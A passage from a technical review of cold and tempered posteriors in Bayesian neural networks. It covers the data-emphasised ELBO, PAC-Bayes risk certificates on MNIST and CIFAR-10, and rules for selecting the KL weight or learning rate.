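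These are limits, and real networks can be far from them. At c = 0.95, the variance fell to 0.29 at a width of about 1,000 and had risen to only 0.36 at 268 million units, still well below its limit of 0.50. The recommended rate also depends on how the network scales its outputs. Earlier work that divided the output by M instead of √M arrived at temperatures of order 1/M, but under that scaling the prior collapses onto a single function as the network widens.

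Zhang and Randrianarisoa leave cooling for later work, but their comparison of the penalty for shifting the means with the gain in likelihood already shows how cooling affects the mean. Cooling strengthens the likelihood by a factor of 1/T. It also narrows the prior, which raises the penalty by the same factor, so T cancels. Once M exceeds n²|R|²/(σ⁴d), the means are therefore zero at every temperature. As in linear regression, cooling leaves the mean unchanged, but here it is the prior mean.

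### Weighting the data by the number of parameters

For models with many more parameters than examples, Harvey and colleagues propose multiplying the log-likelihood in the ELBO by D/n, where D is the number of parameters. They call the result the data-emphasised ELBO. Since η = λ/n, this sets λ = D, and the shared objective becomes the average loss per example plus the KL penalty per parameter.

Their argument uses regression on D random features, with a standard Gaussian prior on the weights, noise variance σ² and an isotropic q, which has one variance v for all the weights. Write k for the squared length of the feature vector of an example. The terms of the objective that contain v are proportional to

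$$\eta\,\frac{nk}{\sigma^2}\,v + D\,v - D\ln v, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{D}{\eta\,nk/\sigma^2 + D}.$$

Under the ordinary ELBO (η = 1), v approaches the prior variance of 1 as D grows. Under the new rule (η = D/n), v = 1/(k/σ² + 1), which doesn't depend on D. With 20 examples, k = 1 and a noise variance of 0.01, the ordinary ELBO gives v = 0.34 for 1,024 features and 0.998 for a million, while the new rule gives 0.0099 for both.

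With k = 1, this number is the exact posterior variance of the function at an input measured once, so the rule gives the right uncertainty at the training inputs if their feature vectors are orthogonal. If the feature vectors overlap, several examples inform each prediction and the exact variance is smaller. Far from the data, the exact variance is 1, a hundred times what q gives.

In their main experiment, Harvey and colleagues took a ResNet-50 image classifier with more than a million weights, pretrained on a larger dataset, and fine-tuned it on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. Test accuracy was 28.6% with the ordinary ELBO and 87.3% with the reweighted one. They also learned the width of the prior during training, so the two runs differ in more than the spread of q.

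A fairer standard is ordinary training with a grid search for the regularisation strength. On the full 50,000 images, the search took 88.5 hours and the new method took 2.2 hours. The comparison below uses a prior centred on the pre-trained weights.

| Training images | Accuracy, grid search | Accuracy, reweighted ELBO | Log loss, grid search | Log loss, reweighted ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 88.7% | 88.5% | 0.40 | 0.44 |
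| 10,000 | 95.4% | 95.1% | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| 50,000 | 97.3% | 96.8% | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Accuracy was nearly equal, but log loss was worse at every size. With a prior centred on zero, accuracy on the full set was also lower, at 92.9% against 97.0%. Harvey and colleagues computed accuracy from the means of q alone, because averaging ten draws made little difference. The results are good evidence that the rule selects a sensible amount of regularisation with little computation, but weak evidence that the spread of q is right.

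Zhang and Randrianarisoa treat the rule as the case c = 1 in their own analysis. In the simulated dataset above, the rule would give a limiting mean of 2.05 and a limiting variance of 0.41, compared with 1.03 and 0.25 for the exact posterior. Harvey and colleagues say the choice of D/n needs more theoretical support beyond the cases they studied.

### The covariance structure and learned hyperparameters

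A companion paper on Occam's razor, also by Harvey and colleagues, examines how the variance error affects the choice of hyperparameters. People often learn the noise variance and the scale of the signal by maximising the ELBO. For a given q, the ELBO is highest when the noise variance equals the squared residual plus the predictive variance of q, averaged over the training inputs, so a q that is too uncertain there raises the noise estimate.

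In the two-weight regression, if the nine measurements have a variance of 1 around their average, one update raises the estimated noise variance to 1.11 with the exact posterior and to 1.20 with the mean-field one. The next update sets the signal scale to 0.94 and 0.86, respectively. The ratio of squared signal scale to noise variance is then 0.81 with the exact posterior and 0.62 with the mean-field one. A lower ratio shrinks the predictions more, so the mean-field model underfits. The mean of q equals the exact posterior mean only while the hyperparameters are fixed.

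The direction of the error depends on the shape of q's covariance. Harvey and colleagues prove for linear regression that a diagonal covariance underestimates the signal-to-noise ratio, as does a diagonal plus a low-rank matrix, which captures a limited number of correlations. A low-rank covariance with almost no diagonal part overestimates the ratio, because q then has almost no variance in most directions, and the model overfits. Their simulations with 20 examples and 1,024 features showed the errors the theory predicts, which shrank as the rank approached 1,024.

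For the low-rank-plus-diagonal family, either tempering or cooling could restore the right ratio, and the best temperature depended on the rank. So if the restricted family is the reason to change the weight, the correction depends on the family. Cold temperatures correct the families that most people use, but a family too certain at the training inputs would need a warm one.

One could also improve the approximation directly. Some researchers compute the KL penalty between distributions over functions instead of network weights. When both function distributions come from distributions over the same network's weights, this penalty is never larger than the one on the weights, so it can regularise less. But it can be infinite when the prior is defined directly over functions, as a Gaussian process is.

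### Would a bound choose these weights?

The temperatures in this section make a restricted q resemble the exact posterior, or fit the data about as well as ordinary training does. The best λ for a PAC-Bayes bound is the one that minimizes the bound, whether or not q does either.

The rule λ = D is admissible because D is known before the data arrive. But with this choice, the moment term in Catoni's bound for an error rate is D/(8n), which equals 125 for a million weights and 1,000 images. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous.

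Optimising λ doesn't help. For a loss between 0 and C, the gap at the best λ is smaller than C only if the KL penalty plus ln(1/δ) is below 2n, and the best temperature is then above C/4. So for any non-vacuous bound of this type, the best temperature is above 0.25 for error rates and above 2.9 for log loss clipped at 11.5. The rule of Harvey and colleagues gives a temperature of 0.001 or less in the ResNet experiment.

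In the random-feature regression, narrowing the variance of each weight from 1 to 0.0099 adds 1.81 nats of KL, or 1,856 nats for 1,024 weights. With 20 examples, K must stay below 40 for the gap to be smaller than the largest possible loss. Within the isotropic family, the minimiser of the bound would therefore stay close to the prior, which is the collapse that the reweighting was meant to prevent. The KL penalty is large because an isotropic q can narrow the 20 directions that matter only by narrowing all 1,024. A q with a full covariance could narrow only those 20, adding the same 1.81 nats for each if the feature vectors are at right angles.

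Learning the width of the prior reduces the cost. If the prior has the best single variance for the q that training found, the KL penalty is

$$\frac{D}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{average squared shift of the means}}{\text{variance of } q}\right).$$

For a million weights and 1,000 images, keeping this below 2n requires a typical shift of at most 6% of the standard deviation of q. Fine-tuning moves weights less than training from scratch, but the network would still have to work well with random noise added to every weight, sixteen times larger than the learned changes.

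Some PAC-Bayes objectives lead to cold KL weights for reasons unrelated to the variational family. One example is the bound that Pitas and Arbel computed with a prior centred on trained network weights.

Recursive PAC-Bayes, which *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* connects to cold posteriors, splits the data into chunks and uses the q from each chunk as the prior for the next. Each q trains on one chunk, but the bound can evaluate it on that chunk and all later ones. Before the last step, the KL penalty is therefore divided by more examples than q was fitted to. With two equal chunks, the temperature is 0.5 in the first step and 1 in the second. If the first chunk held 1% of the data, its temperature would be 0.01. The data split determines these temperatures, so they would be the same for a q with a full covariance.

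A bound can still be used to evaluate KL weights that minimizing it would never select, because the λ in a certificate need not be the λ used for training. One can train a mean-field q at each of ten temperatures and keep the q with the lowest certificate, with the same small correction as for a grid of λ values.

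## Are bounds tight enough to choose the weight for neural networks?

Training at several KL weights and keeping the network with the lowest certificate makes sense only if the certificate tracks the error on new data. For networks whose prior does not depend on the data, published certificates are usually several times the test error. The KL weight that gives the lowest certificate is also much larger than the one that gives the lowest test error.

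### Computing a certificate for a trained network

Most certificates for neural network classifiers use the binary KL bound of Langford and Seeger. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, every q satisfies

$$\mathrm{kl}(r \parallel R) \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}(q \parallel p) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{kl}(r \parallel R) = r\ln\frac{r}{R} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-R},$$

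where r and R are the average training risk and the average true risk under q. The bound contains no λ. Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, use it as follows.

1. Fix a Gaussian prior with the same standard deviation for every weight, centred on randomly drawn initial weights.
2. Train a mean-field Gaussian q by gradient descent. The error rate has zero gradient almost everywhere, so a surrogate loss replaces it. This is the log loss with probabilities clipped at 10⁻⁵, divided by 11.5 so that it lies between 0 and 1.
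3. Draw 150,000 networks from q and measure their average error on the training images. Since this is only an estimate of r, compute an upper limit on r that holds with probability 0.99.
4. Put that limit and the KL penalty into the binary KL bound, and search numerically for the largest R that satisfies it.

One of their networks had an upper limit of 9.5% on r and a KL penalty of about 8,300 nats. With 60,000 images and δ = 0.025, the right side of the binary KL bound is 0.1385, so R is at most 31.6%. The square-root bound gives 35.8%. The difference matters most at low error rates. If r is zero and the right side is 0.01, the binary KL bound gives 1.0% and the square-root bound gives 7.1%.

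The certificate covers a classifier that draws a new network from q for every image, which is usually the least accurate way to use q. The network above had a test error of 9.2% when used this way, 5.6% with the means of q as its weights, and 5.7% with a majority vote of 100 networks drawn from q.

### The first non-vacuous certificates

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained the first useful certificates for networks with far more weights than training examples. They used SGD to train a network on 55,000 MNIST images to predict whether each digit was below 5, reaching almost zero training error. They then started q at that solution and minimised a square-root bound for 200,000 steps, with log loss in place of the error rate. They centred the prior on SGD's random initial weights and chose its variance from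 a grid, correcting the bound for that choice.

| Hidden layers | Weights | KL penalty | Certificate | Test error of a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 17.0% | 3.4% |
| 1 × 600 | 471,000 | 5,144 | 16.1% | 3.4% |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 18.6% | 3.3% |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 22.3% | 3.5% |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | above 100% | 50.3% |

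The certificates are at least about five times the test error, but they distinguish learning from memorisation. The KL penalty was 39 times as large for the network trained on random labels as for the same network trained on true labels.

For these four networks with true labels, the KL weight implied by the square-root bound corresponds to a temperature between 0.6 and 0.8, close to Bayes' rule. That closeness is partly coincidental, because the temperature depends on how the loss is scaled. Dziugaite and Roy measured log loss in bits and did not clip it. If the loss is rescaled as Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues did, the same kind of bound gives temperatures about twenty times higher.

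### Four training objectives on MNIST

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues classified all ten digits with a fully connected network and with a small convolutional one. They compared three objectives that come from relaxations of the binary KL bound:

- the square-root bound
- a "quadratic" bound, which is tighter than the square-root bound when the true risk is below 25%
- a bound with an adjustable constant, which they optimised together with q.

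The fourth objective was the average log loss plus a coefficient times KL/n. A coefficient of 1 would have given the ELBO, but they tried only values from 10⁻⁵ to 0.1. They tuned all four objectives for the lowest certificate, and this always selected a coefficient of 0.1. Their results for this objective therefore describe a cold posterior, and the comparison does not include the ELBO.

The table shows results for the fully connected network with a data-free prior. The temperatures come from differentiating each objective at its reported solution and converting the loss back to nats.

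| Objective | Approximate T | KL penalty | Certificate | Test error of a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 14 | 4,900 | 33.0% | 14.1% |
| Quadratic | 13 | 8,300 | 31.6% | 9.2% |
| Adjustable constant | 12 | 11,100 | 32.8% | 7.3% |
| Log loss plus 0.1 × KL/n | 0.1 | 41,100 | 55.2% | 2.9% |

The coldest objective has the worst certificate but by far the best test error. The pattern is the same for the convolutional network, where the quadratic bound gives a certificate of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%, while the cold objective gives a certificate of 36.5% and a test error of 1.5%.

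### The KL weight that the binary KL bound implies

None of the four objectives is the binary KL bound itself, because no formula gives its largest R. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, minimise it directly by differentiating the equation that defines R, generalising a technique that Germain and co-authors used in 2009. Write B for the certificate. Close to a solution, minimising B is the same as minimising the shared objective with

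$$\lambda = n\left[\ln\frac{B}{1-B} - \ln\frac{r}{1-r}\right].$$

For the network with r = 9.5% and B = 31.6%, λ is 1.48n. This λ multiplies the error rate, whereas Bayes' rule uses the log loss, so comparing them requires a conversion. García-Pérez and colleagues observed that the error rate and the clipped log loss stay roughly proportional during training. In this network, one nat of log loss corresponds to an error rate of about 0.30, so the temperature is about 2.3. The best error certificate for a mean-field q on MNIST is therefore at a temperature above the 1 of Bayes' rule, but much closer to it than the 12 to 14 of the relaxed bounds.

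Their experiments support this. They trained the same fully connected architecture with the quadratic bound, a new relaxation, and the binary KL bound. With the clipped log loss, the error certificates were 42.5%, 33.5% and 35.6%, respectively. Rescaling the loss to match the error rate lowered them to 34.5%, 32.9% and 32.5%, and also tuning a coefficient on the KL penalty brought all three to 31.5%.

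They explain that the three agree because the gradient of each objective is a weighted sum of the gradients of the training loss and the KL penalty, so a coefficient on the penalty can give one objective the same balance as another at any chosen solution. They also found that the best coefficient can be greater than one, so they prefer "KL modulating" to the usual term, "KL attenuating".

The 31.5% certificate is almost the same as the 31.6% that Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues reported five years earlier for this architecture. Better optimisation of the bound made good certificates easier to reach but barely lowered the best one.

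### Shrinking the KL penalty during training

Many people multiply the KL penalty by a small coefficient during training because the full penalty keeps q close to the prior. The certificate is still valid because it includes the full penalty.

The bound needs no correction for trying several coefficients, because neither the prior nor the bound depends on the coefficient. The sampling step needs a small correction, since it must succeed for every network tried. Choosing the prior's standard deviation by comparing certificates requires the usual correction for considering several priors. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues calculate that even 42 million combinations of settings would add only about 0.0006 to the right side of the bound at n = 30,000.

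They tested the practice on the convolutional network with a data-free prior. The reduced coefficient was 0.001 in their table and 0.0001 in their text.

| Objective | Certificate, original penalty | Test error, original penalty | Certificate, reduced penalty | Test error, reduced penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root | 22.8% | 8.7% | 28.5% | 3.4% |
| Quadratic | 21.7% | 5.1% | 28.2% | 3.1% |
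| Adjustable constant | 22.0% | 4.0% | 32.4% | 2.2% |
| Log loss plus KL/n (original coefficient 0.1) | 36.5% | 1.5% | 49.7% | 1.1% |

In every row, the smaller penalty lowered the test error but raised the certificate. The certificate rose because the trained q no longer minimises the bound.

Reducing the KL weight moderately can tighten the certificate. The relaxed bounds give the KL penalty more weight than the binary KL bound does, so a small reduction moves q towards the minimiser of the binary KL bound, while reducing the weight further moves q away again.

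### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior may depend on data that the certificate doesn't use. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues set the prior's means by ordinary training on half of the MNIST images, trained q on all of them, and computed the certificate on the other half. For the fully connected network, the certificate fell from 31.6% to 2.8%, with a test error of 2.0%. The best earlier certificate for this architecture was 21%. For the convolutional network, the certificate was 1.55% and the test error 1.04%.

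They also trained convolutional networks with up to 15 layers and 13 million weights on CIFAR-10. With a prior trained on 70% of the images, the 15-layer network had a certificate of 16.7% and a test error of 14.8%.

These certificates are tight, but almost all the learning happened before the bound was used. The prior of the 15-layer network already had a test error of 14.9%, and the KL penalty was only a few nats. An ordinary test-set bound for that prior network, computed on the 15,000 images not used to train it, would be about 15.7%, which is lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate. García-Pérez and colleagues leave out learnt priors for this reason, arguing that on harder tasks the method amounts to splitting the data into a training set and a test set.

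The implied temperatures also show this. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the temperature is about 40 with the quadratic objective and more than 200 with the square-root one, so high that q hardly moves from the prior. A good prior thus makes the certificate tight because q can stay close to it, and the KL weight then has little effect.

A low certificate and a low test error conflict again when training on the remaining data can still improve on the prior. For the nine-layer network, a prior trained on half of CIFAR-10 had a test error of 25.2%. Further training with the cold objective lowered the error to 22.0%, with a certificate of 86.3%. The square-root objective had the lowest certificate, 29.0%, but its test error of 25.4% was no better than the prior's.

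A certificate based on a learnt prior uses only the images kept out of the prior's training. Recursive PAC-Bayes avoids this loss of data, and *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* reports better guarantees from it than from earlier methods.

### The share of the looseness due to the mean-field family

A certificate can be loose because the bound itself is loose or because a mean-field q comes nowhere near minimising it. *Estimating optimal PAC-Bayes bounds with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (Ujváry, Flamich et al., 2023) separates these causes by replacing the mean-field q with samples from the Gibbs posterior, the best possible q for a bound linear in the KL penalty.

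They used networks with 16,000 to 118,000 weights on three versions of MNIST, with data-free Gaussian priors. The loss was the log loss, with probabilities clipped at 10⁻⁴, divided by 9.2. They set λ = n for this rescaled loss, which is equivalent to a temperature of 9.2 for the original log loss. They ran four chains of 5,000 samples for each setting.

The KL divergence of the Gibbs posterior from the prior has no formula, so they estimated it in three steps.

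1. The identity for the minimiser of the shared objective gives KL = −λE[r(w)] − ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(−λr(w)) under the prior. The first term needs only samples from the Gibbs posterior.
2. The second term, −ln Z, equals the integral of the average of λr(w) as a parameter β goes from 0 to 1. At each β, the average is over the distribution proportional to the prior times exp(−βλr(w)), so β = 0 is the prior and β = 1 is the Gibbs posterior.
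3. They sampled at a series of values of β and computed the integral with the trapezium rule.

The table compares certificates from the binary KL bound. The binary MNIST task is to classify digits as odd or even, and the images in the second dataset are shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels.

| Dataset | Mean-field certificate | Gibbs certificate | Mean-field test error | Gibbs test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
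| Binary MNIST | 16.4% | 10.8% | 9.3% | 4.2% |
| MNIST, 14 × 14 | 23.8% | 18.6% | 13.1% | 7.2% |
| MNIST | 20.7% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 6.9% |

Using the mean-field family instead of the Gibbs posterior raises the certificate by up to 5.6 percentage points. This increase is a little under half of the gap between the mean-field certificate and the Gibbs posterior's test error on binary MNIST, and about a third and a quarter of it on the other two datasets. The rest of the gap remains even with the Gibbs posterior, so it comes from the bound, the prior and the sampling.

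Sampling affects the comparison because Ujváry and colleagues computed these certificates from only 1,000 to 3,000 draws instead of 150,000. Without the allowance for sampling error, using the family loosens the certificates by about 4 to 5 points on all three datasets.

The Gibbs certificates are estimates rather than guarantees, because no diagnostic can prove that the chains have converged. The argument that the trapezium rule never underestimates the integral also contains a sign error. The claim holds only if the curve is convex, which fails when most networks have a high loss and a few have a low one. Suppose λr(w) is 0 for one network in a thousand under the prior and 10 for the rest. The integral is then 6.9, but the trapezium rule applied to the two end points gives 5.2. Using the value at the left end of each interval would never underestimate the integral, because the curve never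 rises.

The estimates here seem to be conservative. In three of the six settings, the linear bound for the clipped log loss was higher for the Gibbs samples than for the mean-field q, which could not happen if every estimate were exact. Ujváry and colleagues suspect that they considerably overestimated the KL penalty. If so, the mean-field family may loosen the bound by more than the table shows.

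The gap between mean-field certificates and the best ones may also depend on the network. *Optimal PAC-Bayes Bounds and their Variational Approximations* (Ujváry, 2023) finds that this gap shrinks as depth increases, while more data improves the Gibbs certificates more than the mean-field ones. The deeper networks in these experiments also had more outputs, so depth may not be the only cause.

The choice of bound also affects how tight the certificate is, even for the same q. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) evaluated several bounds using language models that judge the safety of other models' outputs. A generalised form of Catoni's bound gave the tightest certificates, ahead of the square-root and binary KL bounds.

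### Does the KL penalty grow with the number of weights?

García-Pérez and colleagues attribute the weak certificates to the KL penalty, which they say scales with the number of weights, although the solutions that networks find vary in far fewer directions. Their strongest evidence is from CIFAR-10 with data-free priors, where guessing has an error of 90%. Their best certificate was 73.8%, from a network with 9,946 weights. A network with 315,722 weights got 75.8%, and larger ones collapsed to the prior. Earlier non-vacuous certificates on CIFAR-10 relied on learnt priors, so these were the first with data-free priors.

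On MNIST, too, the smaller network has the lower certificate. Ujváry and colleagues report a mean-field certificate of 20.7% for a network with 118,000 weights, while Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues report 31.6% for one with about 840,000. The priors and the clipping also differed, so size may not explain the whole gap.

The measured KL penalty grows much more slowly than the number of weights. In Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, using 7.3 times as many weights raised the penalty by a factor of 1.5 and barely changed the training error. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, using 32 times as many weights also raised the penalty by a factor of 1.5.

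The CIFAR-10 figure is little evidence of how large the KL penalty would be at a good fit, because training avoided a high penalty by fitting less, leaving a training error of nearly 60%. With 50,000 images and a training error of 10%, certifying an error below 50% would require a KL penalty of at most about 18,400 nats, or 0.0014 nats per weight in a network with 13 million weights. The results of Dziugaite and Roy are better evidence against proportional growth, since their networks all fitted the data, but the task was easy.

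Some recent bounds do not contain KL(q ∥ p) over the network's weights, so even a tight one would not indicate what coefficient to give that term during training. *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) replaces the term with a divergence between distributions over the data space, so the number of weights does not appear in the bound. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) certifies a network using its held-out error, the stability of its internal representations, and its agreement with a simple classifier built on those representations.

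### Does the best certificate go with the best test error?

Certificates can be a good guide to hyperparameters other than the KL weight. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues trained more than 600 convolutional networks on a tenth of MNIST with the quadratic objective and learnt priors. They varied the prior's standard deviation, the dropout rate, and the learning rate and momentum for both the prior and q. Networks with lower certificates clearly tended to have lower test errors. The same was true of fully connected networks of different depths and widths.

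Those runs all used the same objective, so they differed mostly in how well they were trained. Better training lowers the training error without necessarily raising the KL penalty, which improves both the certificate and the test error. Changing the KL weight instead trades training error against the KL penalty. The certificate includes both terms, while the KL penalty affects the test error only through its effect on the fit.

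The certificate and the test error favor the same change in the KL weight only at high temperatures. In the first experiment of García-Pérez and colleagues, the quadratic objective gave a certificate of 42.5% and a test error of 29.2%. Their new relaxation, which puts less weight on the KL penalty, improved these to 33.5% and 16.3%. The binary KL bound implies a temperature of about 2 on MNIST, so cooling the posterior from a temperature of 13 would be right by either criterion.

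Below that temperature they disagree substantially. Moving from the quadratic objective to the cold one at T = 0.1 cut the test error of the fully connected network from 9.2% to 2.9%, but raised the certificate from 31.6% to 55.2%. Present evidence therefore suggests that minimising a certificate gives the wrong KL weight if the goal is low test error with a mean-field q and a data-free prior.

The variational family seems to cause part of this disagreement. At the same temperature of 9.2, the Gibbs samples had a little over half the test error of the mean-field posterior on MNIST, so a richer q might need less cooling to predict well. But Ujváry and colleagues fixed λ, so their experiment does not show which temperature would be best for the Gibbs posterior on either criterion.

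## Does the weight change predictions, and how is it set in practice?

Cooling greatly reduced the test error of the mean-field networks on MNIST. In a model with few weights and plenty of data, cooling would barely affect predictions. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (McLatchie, Fong and colleagues, 2024) proves this for tempered posteriors under conditions that neural networks don't meet.

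### Why the weight stops mattering in large samples

The simplest way to predict, called plug-in prediction, uses only ŵ, the setting of the weights with the highest likelihood. A tempered posterior averages predictions over many settings. At any fixed η, the posterior narrows around the best setting w* as data accumulate, and ŵ approaches w* too. Both predictions therefore approach the prediction of w*, and the effect of η on predictions shrinks toward zero.

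The proof mainly requires that settings close to w* make predictions close to those of w*, and that the posterior concentrates, meaning that its probability outside a small ball around w* shrinks exponentially with ηn. The gap between the tempered and plug-in predictions then vanishes simultaneously for all η in a fixed interval, such as 0.01 to 100, even if the model is misspecified.

The one-weight example shows how fast this happens. With a flat prior and measurements of variance 1, the expected log loss on a new measurement exceeds the lowest possible value by

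$$\frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{1}{\eta n}\right) + \frac{1 + 1/n}{2\,(1 + 1/(\eta n))} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

The model is correct here, so the best choice is η = 1.

| Measurements | η = 0.01 | η = 0.1 | η = 1 | η = 10 | Plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.790 | 0.347 | 0.457 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.749 | 0.122 | 0.0477 | 0.0495 | 0.0500 |
| 100 | 0.0991 | 0.00675 | 0.00498 | 0.00500 | 0.00500 |
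| 10,000 | 0.000074 | 0.000050 | 0.000050 | 0.000050 | 0.000050 |

For large n, the excess loss is approximately 1/(2n) + 1/(4λ²). The second term grows as λ shrinks, and it is smaller than the first once λ exceeds √(n/2). The common PAC-Bayes choice of λ = √n is close to this threshold. In this model it gives about 50% more excess loss than Bayes' rule, although both excess losses are tiny.

If an overparameterised model has a separate mean for every measurement, each new measurement adds a weight, so there is always one measurement per weight. The first row of the table therefore gives the excess loss per weight however large the dataset is. The posterior never concentrates, so the choice of η always matters.

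Neural networks also have no single best setting of their weights, because swapping two hidden units and their weights leaves the output unchanged. McLatchie and colleagues say their assumptions never hold for Bayesian neural networks, yet they equate the flat curves in their experiments with the cold posterior effect. That comparison is doubtful because T = 1 predicts as well as colder temperatures on a flat curve, whereas the ResNet of Wenzel and colleagues predicted clearly better below T = 1/10. A large difference between temperatures suggests instead that the posterior has not concentrated.

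The fair coin with only two permitted values is another exception, because the posterior has no single best setting to concentrate on.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee good predictions, since in a misspecified model every fixed η leads to the same flawed predictions, those of w*. The choice of η can still matter a lot in small samples. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, five tosses give no heads in 1% of datasets. The plug-in prediction then gives heads zero probability, so its expected log loss is infinite. Any finite η avoids this if the prior is reasonable.

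### A predictive check that gives the same answer at every weight

In 2024 Zafar and Nicholls proposed choosing η with a posterior predictive check, which compares the real data with data simulated from the model fitted at each η.

1. Draw a setting of the weights from the tempered posterior.
2. Simulate a dataset from the untempered model at that setting, and compute its log-likelihood there.
3. Compare this with the log-likelihood of the real data at the posterior mean.

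The p-value is the share of draws in which the simulated data have a lower log-likelihood than the real data. A small p-value means the model fits the real data worse than it fits its own simulations. The rule tries a grid of η values and picks the smallest one whose p-value is at least 0.10.

Le (2026), in *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?*, proves that this rule cannot work in the Gaussian linear model with a flat prior and known noise variance σ². The posterior mean is the least-squares fit at every η, so the log-likelihood of the real data is always the same. The log-likelihood of simulated data, at the setting that generated them, depends only on the simulated noise. The p-value is therefore

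$$P\!\left(\chi^2_n > \frac{\text{sum of squared residuals}}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

for every η. With 100 measurements and an assumed variance of 1, a true variance of 1.5 typically gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the rule rejects every η. A true variance of 0.8 gives about 0.94, so the rule accepts every η and returns the smallest.

If the variance is unknown and has the standard reference prior, the p-value changes with η but doesn't depend on the data. The chosen η can therefore be calculated from the number of examples and weights, and it is usually the smallest on the grid. In a simulation with 80 examples and three weights, the rule always chose η = 0.1. Its 90% prediction intervals contained 97% to 99% of new observations and were 1.5 to 1.9 times as wide as those at η = 1.

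With an informative prior, the p-value depends on both η and the data, but Le attributes this to disagreement between the prior and the data, not to the test detecting a wrong model. The proof doesn't cover the more complex model of changing word meanings on which Zafar and Nicholls reported good results.

### Rules for choosing the weight

| Rule | What it optimises | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
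| Held-out validation | log loss or accuracy on examples kept out of training | a separate fit for every weight |
| Minimising a bound over a grid | the certificate on the true risk | a controlled moment term, and a prior and grid fixed in advance |
| Sequential prediction (Safe-Bayes) | the total average loss on each next example | a new posterior for every example and every weight |
| Matching asymptotic variance | agreement between the posterior's width and the estimate's sampling variance | gradients and curvature at a single best setting |
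| Fisher-divergence selection | the same agreement, measured by the slopes of the two log-densities | gradients and curvature at a single best setting |

Harvey and colleagues instead avoid the search by setting η to the number of parameters divided by the number of examples.

**Held-out validation** becomes unstable when predictive performance barely changes with the weight. In the one-weight example, McLatchie and colleagues chose η by leave-one-out cross-validation on 1,000 simulated datasets. In small samples, the chosen η was usually either zero, which ignores the data, or infinity, which gives the plug-in prediction.

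Ray, Avella Medina and Rush (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering*, found similar behaviour in linear regression with two inputs and up to 5,000 simulated examples. The misspecified version left out a third input that affected the response. When they chose η by squared error on a 30% test split, about half the choices went to infinity, even in large samples, and the others shrank roughly like n^(−0.6).

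Leave-one-out log loss did worse in the misspecified version. The chosen η shrank like 1/n, so λ stayed roughly constant and the posterior never concentrated. This is probably because the missing input raised the residual variance to 2, while the model assumed 1. At λ = 1, the remaining uncertainty about the two weights adds 1 to the predictive variance on average, which makes up the difference. The rule thus chose a posterior that used little of the data because uncertainty about the weights compensated for the underestimated noise. This is consistent with the large-sample theorem, which excludes η that shrinks as fast as 1/n.

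**Minimising a bound** can choose a weight that predicts badly, as it did for the MNIST networks of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues.

Safe-Bayes cannot choose a cold posterior, because its grid ends at η = 1. It is also slow, so Ray and colleagues ran it on only 100 simulated datasets of 5,000 examples and the other rules on 1,000. They also applied the rules to survey data on the wages of 28,155 men. On samples of 5,000, Safe-Bayes chose η close to 1, while leave-one-out log loss always chose η = ∞. With at most five coefficients to estimate, both choices should give nearly the same predictions.

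**Matching asymptotic variance** aims at correct uncertainty about the weights instead of good predictions. Let J be the average curvature of the loss at the best setting, and I the average outer product of its gradients, which measures how much the gradient varies between examples. In large samples, the estimate ŵ has covariance J⁻¹IJ⁻¹/n, while the Gibbs posterior has covariance J⁻¹/(ηn). The two agree at η = 1 if the model is correct. Otherwise a single η usually can't make them equal, and the two rules make different compromises:

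$$\eta_{\text{match}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(J I^{-1} J)}{\operatorname{tr}(J)}, \qquad \eta_{\text{Fisher}} = \frac{\operatorname{tr}(J)}{\operatorname{tr}(I)}.$$

The matching rule comes from Lyddon, Holmes and Walker. Onizuka (2026) derives the other rule in *Learning rate selection via weighted Fisher divergence* and proves that its η is never larger than the matching rule's, so its posterior is at least as wide. With one weight, both rules equal J/I. If a model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the true variance is 2, both give η = 1/2, the same correction as in the earlier example.

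The rules can fail when the model has two weights. Suppose J is the identity and I has diagonal entries 1 and 4, so the two estimates have variances 1/n and 4/n. Matching gives η = 0.625 and a posterior variance of 1.6/n for both weights, while the Fisher divergence gives η = 0.4 and a variance of 2.5/n. Both posteriors are too wide for the first weight and too narrow for the second.

Fisher-divergence selection also depends on the units used for the weights. Measuring the second weight in units ten times smaller raises the selected value from 0.4 to 0.97, even though the data are the same. Matching has the same problem. Onizuka also gives a version based on the KL divergence, which selects 0.4 in any units.

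These rules have a more serious problem with overparameterised networks, which fit the training data almost perfectly. In a two-class logistic model that gives every correct training label a probability of 0.999, the gradients are so small compared with the curvature that both rules give η = 999. This narrows the posterior as if the close fit had determined the weights precisely.

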